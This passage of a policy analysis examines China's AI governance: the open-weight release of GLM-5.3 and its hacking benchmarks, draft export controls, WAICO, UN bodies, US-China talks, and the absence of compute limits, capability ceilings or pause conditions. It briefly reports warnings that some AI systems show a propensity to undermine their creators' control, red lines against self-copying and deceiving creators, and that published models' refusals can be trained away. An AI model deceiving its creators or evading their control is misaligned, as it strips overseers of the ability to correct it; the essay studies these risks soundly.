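| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 130 | 54.4 |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 83.8 | 247 | 78.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 293 | 76.5 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best American models in the table at finding flaws but was well behind them at turning a flaw into an attack. It was also far ahead of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published less than three weeks earlier.

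Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the new licence allows anyone to run, modify and sell the model, but requires organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion to go through a security review before offering it to others as a service. The requirement covers the largest cloud companies, which have security teams and can watch for abuse, but exempts small companies that have no security team and can't watch for abuse. The requirement would make more sense as a commercial term, and other Chinese developers had begun to ask outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

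The delay was a real precaution, unusual for a Chinese developer. It probably gave Z.ai time to strengthen the model's refusals and its partners a head start on fixing flaws. But Z.ai announced the length of the wait before it had finished the evaluation, which suggests that the release did not depend on the results. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

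The precaution did not cover the whole product line either. In the same week, Z.ai released a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with its weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Closed developers like these can later change who gets access, whereas Z.ai could choose only when to release its model.

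### Who decides what is sensitive

Z.ai made its own decision about GLM-5.3, but Chinese lawyers and officials were already discussing whether companies should have that choice. Earlier expert drafts of a national AI law listed exemptions for open-source AI, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by FAR.AI. By 2026 some scholars wanted the opposite for the strongest models.

At a roundtable convened by a division of China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a "negative list" of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could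 help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, Huang's list would have kept GLM-5.3 permanently closed, and probably Kimi K3 as well.

In June 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). But in July, the heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

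The first official step came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

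The controls would apply when someone deploys a model overseas that contains restricted technology, but not when foreigners use it through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This distinction protects Chinese technology while letting Chinese companies sell AI services abroad. It also makes some sense for safety, because a developer that serves a model through an API can watch for abuse and block users.

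In July, Rebecca Arcesati found it unclear whether the talk of export controls came from concern about misaligned AI or fear of losing technology to foreigners. The draft is mostly evidence of the second, since a computing cluster would be valuable to a rival but is no more dangerous abroad than at home. The entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities fit a third concern, the misuse of AI for hacking. None of the entries that the press described sets a level of general ability above which a company must keep its model's weights private.

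EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that a registration requirement for some transfers took effect immediately, although the catalogue was still a draft at the end of October. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

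Registration gives the Chinese state a say before a company publishes a model, which the Action Plan did not propose. The plan's term "non-sensitive" also left open who decides what qualifies. Under registration, two ministries decide this, at least for Chinese technology, mainly by considering what China would lose. Foreign governments worried about misuse of a Chinese model have no part in that decision. The final catalogue, whatever it contains, will come too late to affect GLM-5.3.

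## International coordination through the UN, standards bodies and a new organization

Four items of the Action Plan deal with international forums, where foreign governments can raise the question of which models China lets its companies publish, although they do not decide it. Item 11 treats the United Nations as the "main channel" for governing AI. Item 8 relies on three international standards bodies. Item 12 asks the leading AI countries to help poorer ones build AI capacity, and item 13 encourages exchange among companies and researchers. China also proposed a new body, WAICO, on the day the plan appeared. The plan does not mention direct talks with the United States, which the two governments agreed to open ten months later.

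To limit AI development, a forum would have to include the countries that own the computing power and be able to check that they were keeping to the limit. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An agreement between those two countries would therefore cover about 90% of that computing power, compared with about 25% for an agreement among every country except the United States.

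| Channel | What it can decide | Could it agree on a limit? | Could it verify one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | What its reports contain | No | No, though it could assess the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nothing binding | No, but governments could use it to prepare a treaty | No |
| ITU, ISO and IEC | Voluntary technical standards | No, but they could define how to measure one | Only through outside auditors |
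| Capacity building | How donors spend their aid | Only as a condition of aid | Only if recipients accept inspection |
| Companies and researchers | Their own conduct | Yes, for themselves | Only if they let outsiders in |
| WAICO | Its own programme | Only for its members | It has no publicly known power to |
| US-China talks | Whatever both governments accept | Yes | Yes, if both allow it |

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

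The two UN bodies did not yet exist when the Action Plan appeared. Item 11 supported creating them, and the General Assembly did so a month later in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. Little of the credit belongs to the plan, since UN members had already committed to both bodies in 2024.

Under the resolution, the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, Huanqiu reported. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss policy and look for consensus. Iraq's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted fair access to AI and wanted developing countries to participate fully in shaping the rules. Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, also stressed capacity building.

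The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. In the summary, it promises a "balanced" analysis, without undue optimism or pessimism. On frontier AI, the panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It also warned that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

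That warning supports acting early, but the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately gave no advice on how. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs argued policy recommendations would politicize the panel's work on evidence. The UN's climate panel does not set emission targets either, but governments meet every year under a climate treaty to debate them. AI has no such treaty, so for now the panel's findings go to the Dialogue.

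The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states as well as companies, researchers and civil society. One of its four themes was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and another included human oversight. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system and for controls on autonomous weapons. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

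The session got mixed reviews at a private meeting later that month. Several participants thought the panel's report had moved the UN beyond capacity building and into safety, and more than one called Geneva the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, which is one reason agreement on safety might be slow. Most other groups ranked safety first.

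Timing is also a problem. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. If the panel's doubling rate holds, agents will be able to handle software tasks about three to six times as large by then.

The UN could still produce a limit another way, because the General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by majority vote. It did so for nuclear weapons in 2016, and 122 countries approved a treaty banning them the following year. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it. A UN majority could ban dangerous AI training in the same way, but the ban would have little effect unless the United States and China accepted it.

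### Standards bodies

Item 8 refers to the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Governments are members of the ITU, and national standards bodies are members of ISO and the IEC. Their standards are voluntary until a law or contract requires them, but under World Trade Organization rules, countries should base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

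None of the three bodies can forbid anyone to train a model, but they could settle how to measure what a government wants to limit. For example, if a treaty banned training runs above a certain number of operations, someone would have to decide whether to count only the first and largest stage of training or the later stages too. A rule that counted only the first stage would treat GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 as equally large, despite the gap in their hacking skills.

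Standards can also support a limited kind of checking. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, outside auditors certify that a company has the required procedures, including a process for assessing risks. Certification doesn't measure how dangerous the company's models are, and an auditor reviewing procedures might not notice an undeclared training run.

The Chinese think tank CAICT launched an initiative at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, inviting organizations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating large models. A workshop at the same summit built on the ITU's own work on benchmarks. Both fit item 8, and shared tests would also make mutual recognition of results easier. But organizations can accept the invitation without giving anything up, and CAICT cannot oblige them to contribute their most revealing tests.

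### Help for poorer countries

Item 12 has led to more visible activity than the other three, probably because China can carry out most of it alone. At the July 2026 conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars (Thome, 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). He also announced AI cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system for weather warnings.

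Such programmes determine how a donor spends its money and who gets trained, but they could also support restraint if the help came with conditions. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar agreement for AI might offer cheap computing power to governments that let inspectors see how companies use it. Item 12 proposes no such exchange, and few governments would welcome one from a donor that accepted no inspections itself.

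Capacity building would also eventually make verification harder. Most of the largest AI supercomputers are now in two countries, and the more item 12 spreads computing power, the more places inspectors would have to watch. But the data centres a poor country can afford are unlikely to be used to train a frontier model soon, so this isn't a good reason to deny it one.

### Companies and researchers

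The companies covered by item 13 could agree to a limit faster than any government, because they decide what to train. But they would also have strong reasons to cheat, since a company that secretly kept training could get months ahead of its rivals, who couldn't check without access to its data centres. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also break competition law.

Thome reports that American participation has fallen at the Shanghai conference, one of the meetings where such an agreement could begin. Elon Musk took part at a high level until 2025, and past speakers include the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. None of them attended in 2026. Specialists on China and AI policy still came, so the decline is clearest among famous guests, who matter more for publicity than for technical exchange.

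A newer forum in Geneva, the AI for Good Global Commission, brings together heads of state and company executives. Tanner and colleagues list executives from the American and Canadian companies Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cohere, Google and Qualcomm among its roughly 44 members. At its first meeting, on 8 July 2026, the commission chose to prioritize the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This is a worthy aim, but it doesn't require any company to give anything up.

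### What the WAICO agreement contains

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a day before that year's conference opened. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters are in Shanghai.

The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the members. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU did not sign.

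More countries signed within weeks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds that Georgia and Tanzania signed the same day and Dominica the day before. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua.

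China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Twelve days later, the Russian news site Vesti reported that Russia's government had accepted it too. WAICO was not yet fully operating at that point. The Chinese Foreign Ministry still described it as under preparation and promised to get it running.

Xinhua reported in July that the agreement sets out WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership. The official accounts of the signing and ratification do not specify whether each member has one vote, whether decisions need consensus or whether China has a veto. They also mention no power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or punish a member. An organization meant to verify limits would need at least the power to inspect laboratories, and its founders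 would have had good reason to announce it.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's three main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The RCC is a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's founding members belong. Its notice also lists "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among the objectives.

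Xinhua describes three future tasks for WAICO, none of which concerns safety. WAICO will give priority to capacity building, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage them to build open-source projects together. Finally, it will support the UN, including the Global Digital Compact. A year earlier, deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu had said that the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Guidelines are no longer the first task, but they may still come, since the second task includes building policy consensus.

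The same Xinhua account assures governments that joining WAICO will not place "unnecessary" constraints or limits (不必要的约束和限制) on their AI development. This wording leaves room for limits that members might one day agree are necessary. Still, an organization that recruits members with this assurance would find it awkward to restrict their AI development later.

### The two plans of July 2026

China released two more plans at the conference the day after the signing. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the eight parts of the 2026 cooperation plan as data, computing power, open source, the use of AI in industry, training, rules and standards, safety governance, and "AI for Good". Safety is one of eight parts in this plan, compared with one of thirteen items in the 2025 Action Plan.

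The safety part calls for closer cooperation between countries. Xinhua describes its subject as "AI security and governance" and Lexis China as "AI safety governance", so translators of the new plan still face the problem that *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Neither summary mentions a test that a model must pass or a result that would require development to stop. On AI agents, the plan promotes "standardized application and innovative development", which means more agents and some order in how people use them.

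The 2026 ethics plan deals more with risk. Xinhua reports that it covers the whole life of an AI system, from research to use, and calls for "categorized and tiered risk prevention and control". Item 10 of the Action Plan had only proposed to "explore" categorized and tiered management. The ethics plan also promotes sharing technology for making models explainable, protecting privacy and reducing bias, and encourages companies along the supply chain to clarify who is responsible for what.

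A bigger improvement is that the industry ministry will work with international organizations to carry out the ethics plan, whereas nobody publicly took charge of the Action Plan. But the ethics plan asks other countries to act "in light of their national conditions", which lets each government decide how much risk control it needs. A country could put a frontier model in its lowest risk grade and still claim to be following the plan.

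### A seat for the excluded, or a vehicle for Beijing

Supporters of WAICO present it as a way to include countries left out of AI governance. Guterres, who attended the signing, told the conference that a "handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say, Xinhua reported. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly underrepresented in it.

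The complaint about exclusion has a solid basis. Two countries own most of the leading computing power. The G7 discussed frontier AI with company executives at its June 2026 summit, with five guest countries present but most of the developing world absent. The UN panel argues that the AI divide comes partly from unequal influence over the technology's development, which cheaper access to finished models would not fix.

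It is harder to establish whether WAICO gives small countries that influence. All its members already have a seat at the UN's Dialogue, and how much influence a seat at WAICO adds depends on the voting rules. If decisions require consensus, Laos could block a Chinese proposal, but if votes are weighted by financial contributions, China would probably win most of them. Guterres's praise doesn't settle this, since a Secretary-General has good reason to be polite to a new body that promises to support the UN.

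Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organization that defends free expression, sees WAICO as a way for China to build its own institutions into global AI governance. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak think tank, Caster argues that institutions shape what counts as good practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks. WAICO could do this without replacing any existing forum. Its members could pick up China's approach at WAICO and promote it in the UN.

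Caster's main evidence is the wider pattern of Chinese diplomacy. In the week of WAICO's launch, China gave a UN digital security body a position paper defending "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state should control its own part of the internet. Caster writes that in practice this means deferring to governments that control information. Caster also points to Serbia, a European founding member of WAICO, as a warning to the EU, but concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful".

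Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO is mainly about writing rules. Blablová describes it as a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding or how it will work. China would gain a wider range of partners, a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI. Norms might then spread with the technology, as the law professor Zhang Huibin expects with open-weight models.

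Blablová's account fits the evidence best. China was already offering training places and cooperation centres, and the three tasks that Xinhua listed are mostly about supplying AI. Caster's concern could still prove right in the longer term, because officials who train in Shanghai may well come to prefer Chinese standards. But the founding members' other choices suggest that they are keeping their options open. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips and AI supply chains, around three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement.

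Blablová also thinks WAICO could improve safety by encouraging Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. Many WAICO members will be running these models in hospitals and ministries, so they would have a direct interest in better testing. If enough customers asked for the same test results, no treaty would be needed.

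None of these assessments treats WAICO as a place to limit frontier AI. Even if all its members agreed on a limit and kept to it, the limit would not cover the United States, which has three-quarters of the leading computing power.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had revived interest in the subject, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. An earlier attempt had produced a shared commitment, though slowly. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 without issuing a joint statement, but that November Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covered only one use of AI and had no means of verification.

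By late 2026, the new dialogue had apparently not even led to a standing channel for reporting AI incidents, though such a channel would not require either country to slow down.

A limit on development would be much harder, partly because of how each government supervises its own companies. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. Tanner and colleagues stress that the arrangement is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Trump administration could therefore promise China little about what American companies would train unless it gave itself new powers. It does have some power over releases, which it used in its export order against Anthropic, also in June 2026.

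The order also gives leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and classifies the process for deciding which models it covers. These choices make sense for protecting American networks from hackers, but not for exchanging test results with China, whose own hackers are among those the agencies worry about. A better counterpart for Chinese testers would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the centre's tests will be connected to the new arrangement.

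China's filing system gives it stronger legal powers over releases than the United States has, but China has no single testing body for the Americans to deal with. Each government would also have to show the other information it would rather hide, such as how much computing power a company has or what its unreleased models can do. Inspections are meant for countries that distrust each other, as these two do, but they would first have to agree on what the inspectors may see.

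## The missing limits on compute, capability and pace

American and Chinese inspectors would need a limit to check against, but the Action Plan doesn't set one. It has no compute limit, which would ban training runs or stocks of computing power above a stated size. It has no capability ceiling, which would ban building or releasing AI with a stated dangerous ability. It also has no pause condition, which would require development or release to stop after a specified event or test result until someone had fixed the problem.

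The plan calls for greater scale and speed wherever it addresses them. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, item 1 calls on everyone from governments to individual citizens to "accelerate the development of digital infrastructure" and to "maximize" AI's potential. Item 2 encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" and an "innovation-friendly policy environment", and attaches no safety condition to the experiments. Item 4 calls on countries to "speed up" construction of computing power, data centres, clean power and networks. A commentary in China Daily (2025) praises the plan for treating AI as "a strategic resource for global development", and these items fit that description.

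The Chinese text on Huanqiu is no more cautious. It uses *jiakuai* (加快), "speed up", three times about infrastructure and once about technical standards, and has no word for slowing, pausing or stopping. The only numbers in the English version of the 13 items are the "2030" in the name of a UN development agenda and a reference to "two mechanisms" at the UN.

Two phrases in the plan could be read as limits. Item 8 calls on countries to "balance technological progress, risk prevention, and social ethics", and item 10 calls for "targeted prevention and response measures". A government could cite either phrase whether it halted a dangerous project or let it continue and wrote a report about it. A working limit has to set a threshold and specify who must act, what triggers action, who verifies compliance and what the penalty is.

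### A line on training runs

The best-known legal compute threshold is in the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a week after the Action Plan appeared. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

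That rule sets a numerical threshold, binds the developer and gives a regulator power to check and punish, as a working limit would. But crossing the threshold triggers duties rather than a ban, so a company that fulfils them may train a model a thousand times larger.

Outsiders can often estimate whether a model is above the line. The usual formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

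where a token is a word or part of a word. As a model reads one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six.

DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

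6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about a third of the EU's threshold. The hardware figures agree. DeepSeek's technical report gives about 2.7 million hours of chip time for this stage, which implies some 340 trillion operations a second per chip, a plausible speed for the Nvidia chips it used.

Like DeepSeek-V3, other Chinese models were below the EU's compute threshold. The same formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2, released two weeks before the Action Plan, and about 4.8 × 10²⁴ for the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The EU's threshold would not have covered any of the three if China had copied it into the plan.

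Compute is attractive as a measure mainly because anyone can check it from two published figures, before the model has done anything dangerous. But the result depends heavily on how the rule is drafted. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the same model at six times the threshold. The formula covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage. The EU rule also counts later training and the production of artificial training data, but no training threshold counts the compute a reasoning model uses when it answers.

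The more serious problem is that compute is a loose guide to what a model can do. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about six times as much compute for GPT-4 in 2023 as DeepSeek later used for V3, yet V3 outscored it on most tests. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That is below the threshold in California's SB 53, though many of these models may still exceed the EU's, which is ten times lower.

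According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs used alone would miss capable models and had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than its competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently, although it can't see their data. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

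A fixed threshold also ages quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold to follow the ability, but smaller runs are harder to find. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and, with cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. A 90-day training run would then need roughly the following:

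| Size of run, FLOP | Chips | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 |

Inspectors could find the largest of these from satellite pictures or electricity records, but the smallest would fit inside an ordinary data centre alongside customers running everyday business software.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, notes that some proposed treaties would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than outsiders thought, the post argues, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models and that the strongest may have used more compute. A high threshold would therefore still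 cover some of the most important models, at least in the year they come out.

Despite these faults, an enforceable compute limit isn't hard to write. It might forbid any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, require owners to declare every cluster of more than 50,000 chips, allow foreign inspections, and oblige governments to cut power to undeclared clusters. An owner who stayed just under 50,000 chips would need about 19 months to complete a forbidden run, which leaves time to detect it.

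Item 4 of the Action Plan calls for a "unified computing power standard system", which could support a limit on compute, since a limit would need agreed units. However, the clause appears beside the call for "interoperable" infrastructure, and its evident purpose is to make computing power easier to share.

### Warnings against building too much

In 2025, Chinese leaders warned against excessive AI investment, but those warnings were not an early form of compute limit. Item 5 of the Action Plan touches on the same concern, asking countries to "avoid redundant investment and resource waste".

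In July 2025, Xi Jinping cautioned local governments against overinvesting in AI. A month later, Zhang Kailin of the state planning agency said the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", according to Fortune. Zhang said provinces should develop AI according to their own strengths and stop duplicating each other's projects. Officials wanted to avoid repeating what happened in the electric vehicle industry, where too many factories helped push prices down across the economy.

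These reasons are purely economic. An economic planner's objection to half-empty data centres that lose money would not stop a dangerous training run in a full, profitable one, as a safety limit would. At the same briefing, the planning agency promised more support for private "dark horses", apparently meaning companies that might repeat DeepSeek's sudden rise. Fortune's own reading was that Beijing wanted a more calibrated approach without slowing overall progress.

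Reducing duplication could even lead to larger training runs, because a planner who merged data centres to save money would also bring their chips together. Fortune cites a Bloomberg News analysis which found that Chinese companies hoped to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres across the country's western deserts. Scattered among many owners, the chips would serve many small projects. If they all worked on one model, at the speed assumed above, they could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than a hundred times what training DeepSeek-V3 took.

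### Red lines that someone could verify

A capability ceiling would directly limit what a model can do, which compute measures only roughly. It would need a list of forbidden abilities, a test for each with a failing mark, a laboratory to run the tests and a duty to withhold any model that fails. The testing system in item 10 has no failing mark.

A group of leading scientists met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and produced a firmer proposal than the plan, which appeared in the same city the next day. The proposal, the Shanghai Consensus, came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. According to Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed it, the statement calls for developers to provide assurance that their systems are safe, for investment in AI that is safe by design, and for commitments to global, verifiable red lines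 for how AI behaves. It also warns that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control.

The signatories included prominent figures from China as well as abroad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan, the former deputy foreign minister Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun, and researchers from Shanghai AI Lab also signed. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt also proposed red lines on the main stage of the conference.

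The Action Plan was probably finished before the Consensus, so its silence on red lines was hardly a reply to that document. But there had been time to consider them, because an earlier meeting in the same series, in Beijing in March 2024, had published a list. It included AI copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving its creators.

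The Shanghai Consensus calls for limits but does not impose any. A treaty would still have to define a test for whether an AI is "deceiving its creators", whose result two hostile governments would both accept. Shanghai AI Lab's voluntary framework, with its red and yellow lines, went some way towards such a test in the same week.

Limiting behaviour is also different from limiting capability. A model that is able to shut down a power grid but reliably refuses to do so would comply with a red line on behaviour but exceed a ceiling on capability. While the developer controls the model, the behavioural rule is more sensible because it allows the model to keep useful skills that it handles properly. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with some skill can train the refusals away, so the risk depends on what the model is able to do. Because Chinese companies publish many of their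 best models, a ceiling on capability would reduce risk more than the kind of red line the scientists proposed.

A limit on building dangerous models is harder to apply than one on releasing them. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, by which point the prohibited model already exists. To comply, they would have to test saved versions during training, stop when one came close to the limit, and test again after every later round of training. A limit on release requires testing only the finished model, but it does not address theft or a company's internal use of a dangerous model.

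The closest a Chinese official had come to proposing a ceiling was in July 2023, when Ambassador Zhang Jun told a UN Security Council briefing on AI that leading technology companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences" (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). The United Nations verbatim record has the same wording. The statement specifies who should act and covers development as well as use. Zhang did not specify which technologies or consequences he meant, so a company could argue that almost any model fell outside the description. Still, the Action Plan does not go even this far, because it contains no request for companies to refrain from developing anything.

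### A stop button, and when to press it

Zhang Jun's better-known remark in the same speech was that testing over the whole life of an AI system should ensure that humans can "press the stop button at critical moments". The UN's record has "pause button". The difference would matter in a treaty, because a government that pauses a project, rather than giving it up, must also decide what would allow it to resume. Under either translation, the remark is about being able to halt a system, whereas a pause condition is a rule about when someone must do so.

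*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the "stop button" version. The memo is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. It collects encouraging Chinese statements, so it isn't a balanced sample, but it shows what Beijing has been willing to say in public. One of its strongest examples is from January 2025, six months before the Action Plan, when Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everybody ignores. He suggested discussing "robust rules" at the UN but did not propose that anyone slow down.

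Others at the 2023 Security Council meeting came closer to setting a condition. Mozambique's representative said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor it. This proposal has a trigger, but the trigger leads only to negotiations, and the representative didn't say who would judge the evidence. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who briefed the same meeting, had signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It therefore had an actor, a threshold, a minimum length and a consequence. The laboratories didn't pause, and governments imposed no moratorium.

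In 2024 Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a "45-degree law" for the pace of AI development, under which safety should advance in proportion to ability. On a graph of ability against safety, AI should stay close to the diagonal. Concordia AI reports that Huo Fupeng, an official from the state planning agency, praised the law at the conference's safety session on the day the Action Plan was published. If followed, the law would require a developer to hold back a model whose abilities had outrun its safeguards. But ability and safety have no common unit of measurement, so a developer can always claim that its model is on the diagonal.

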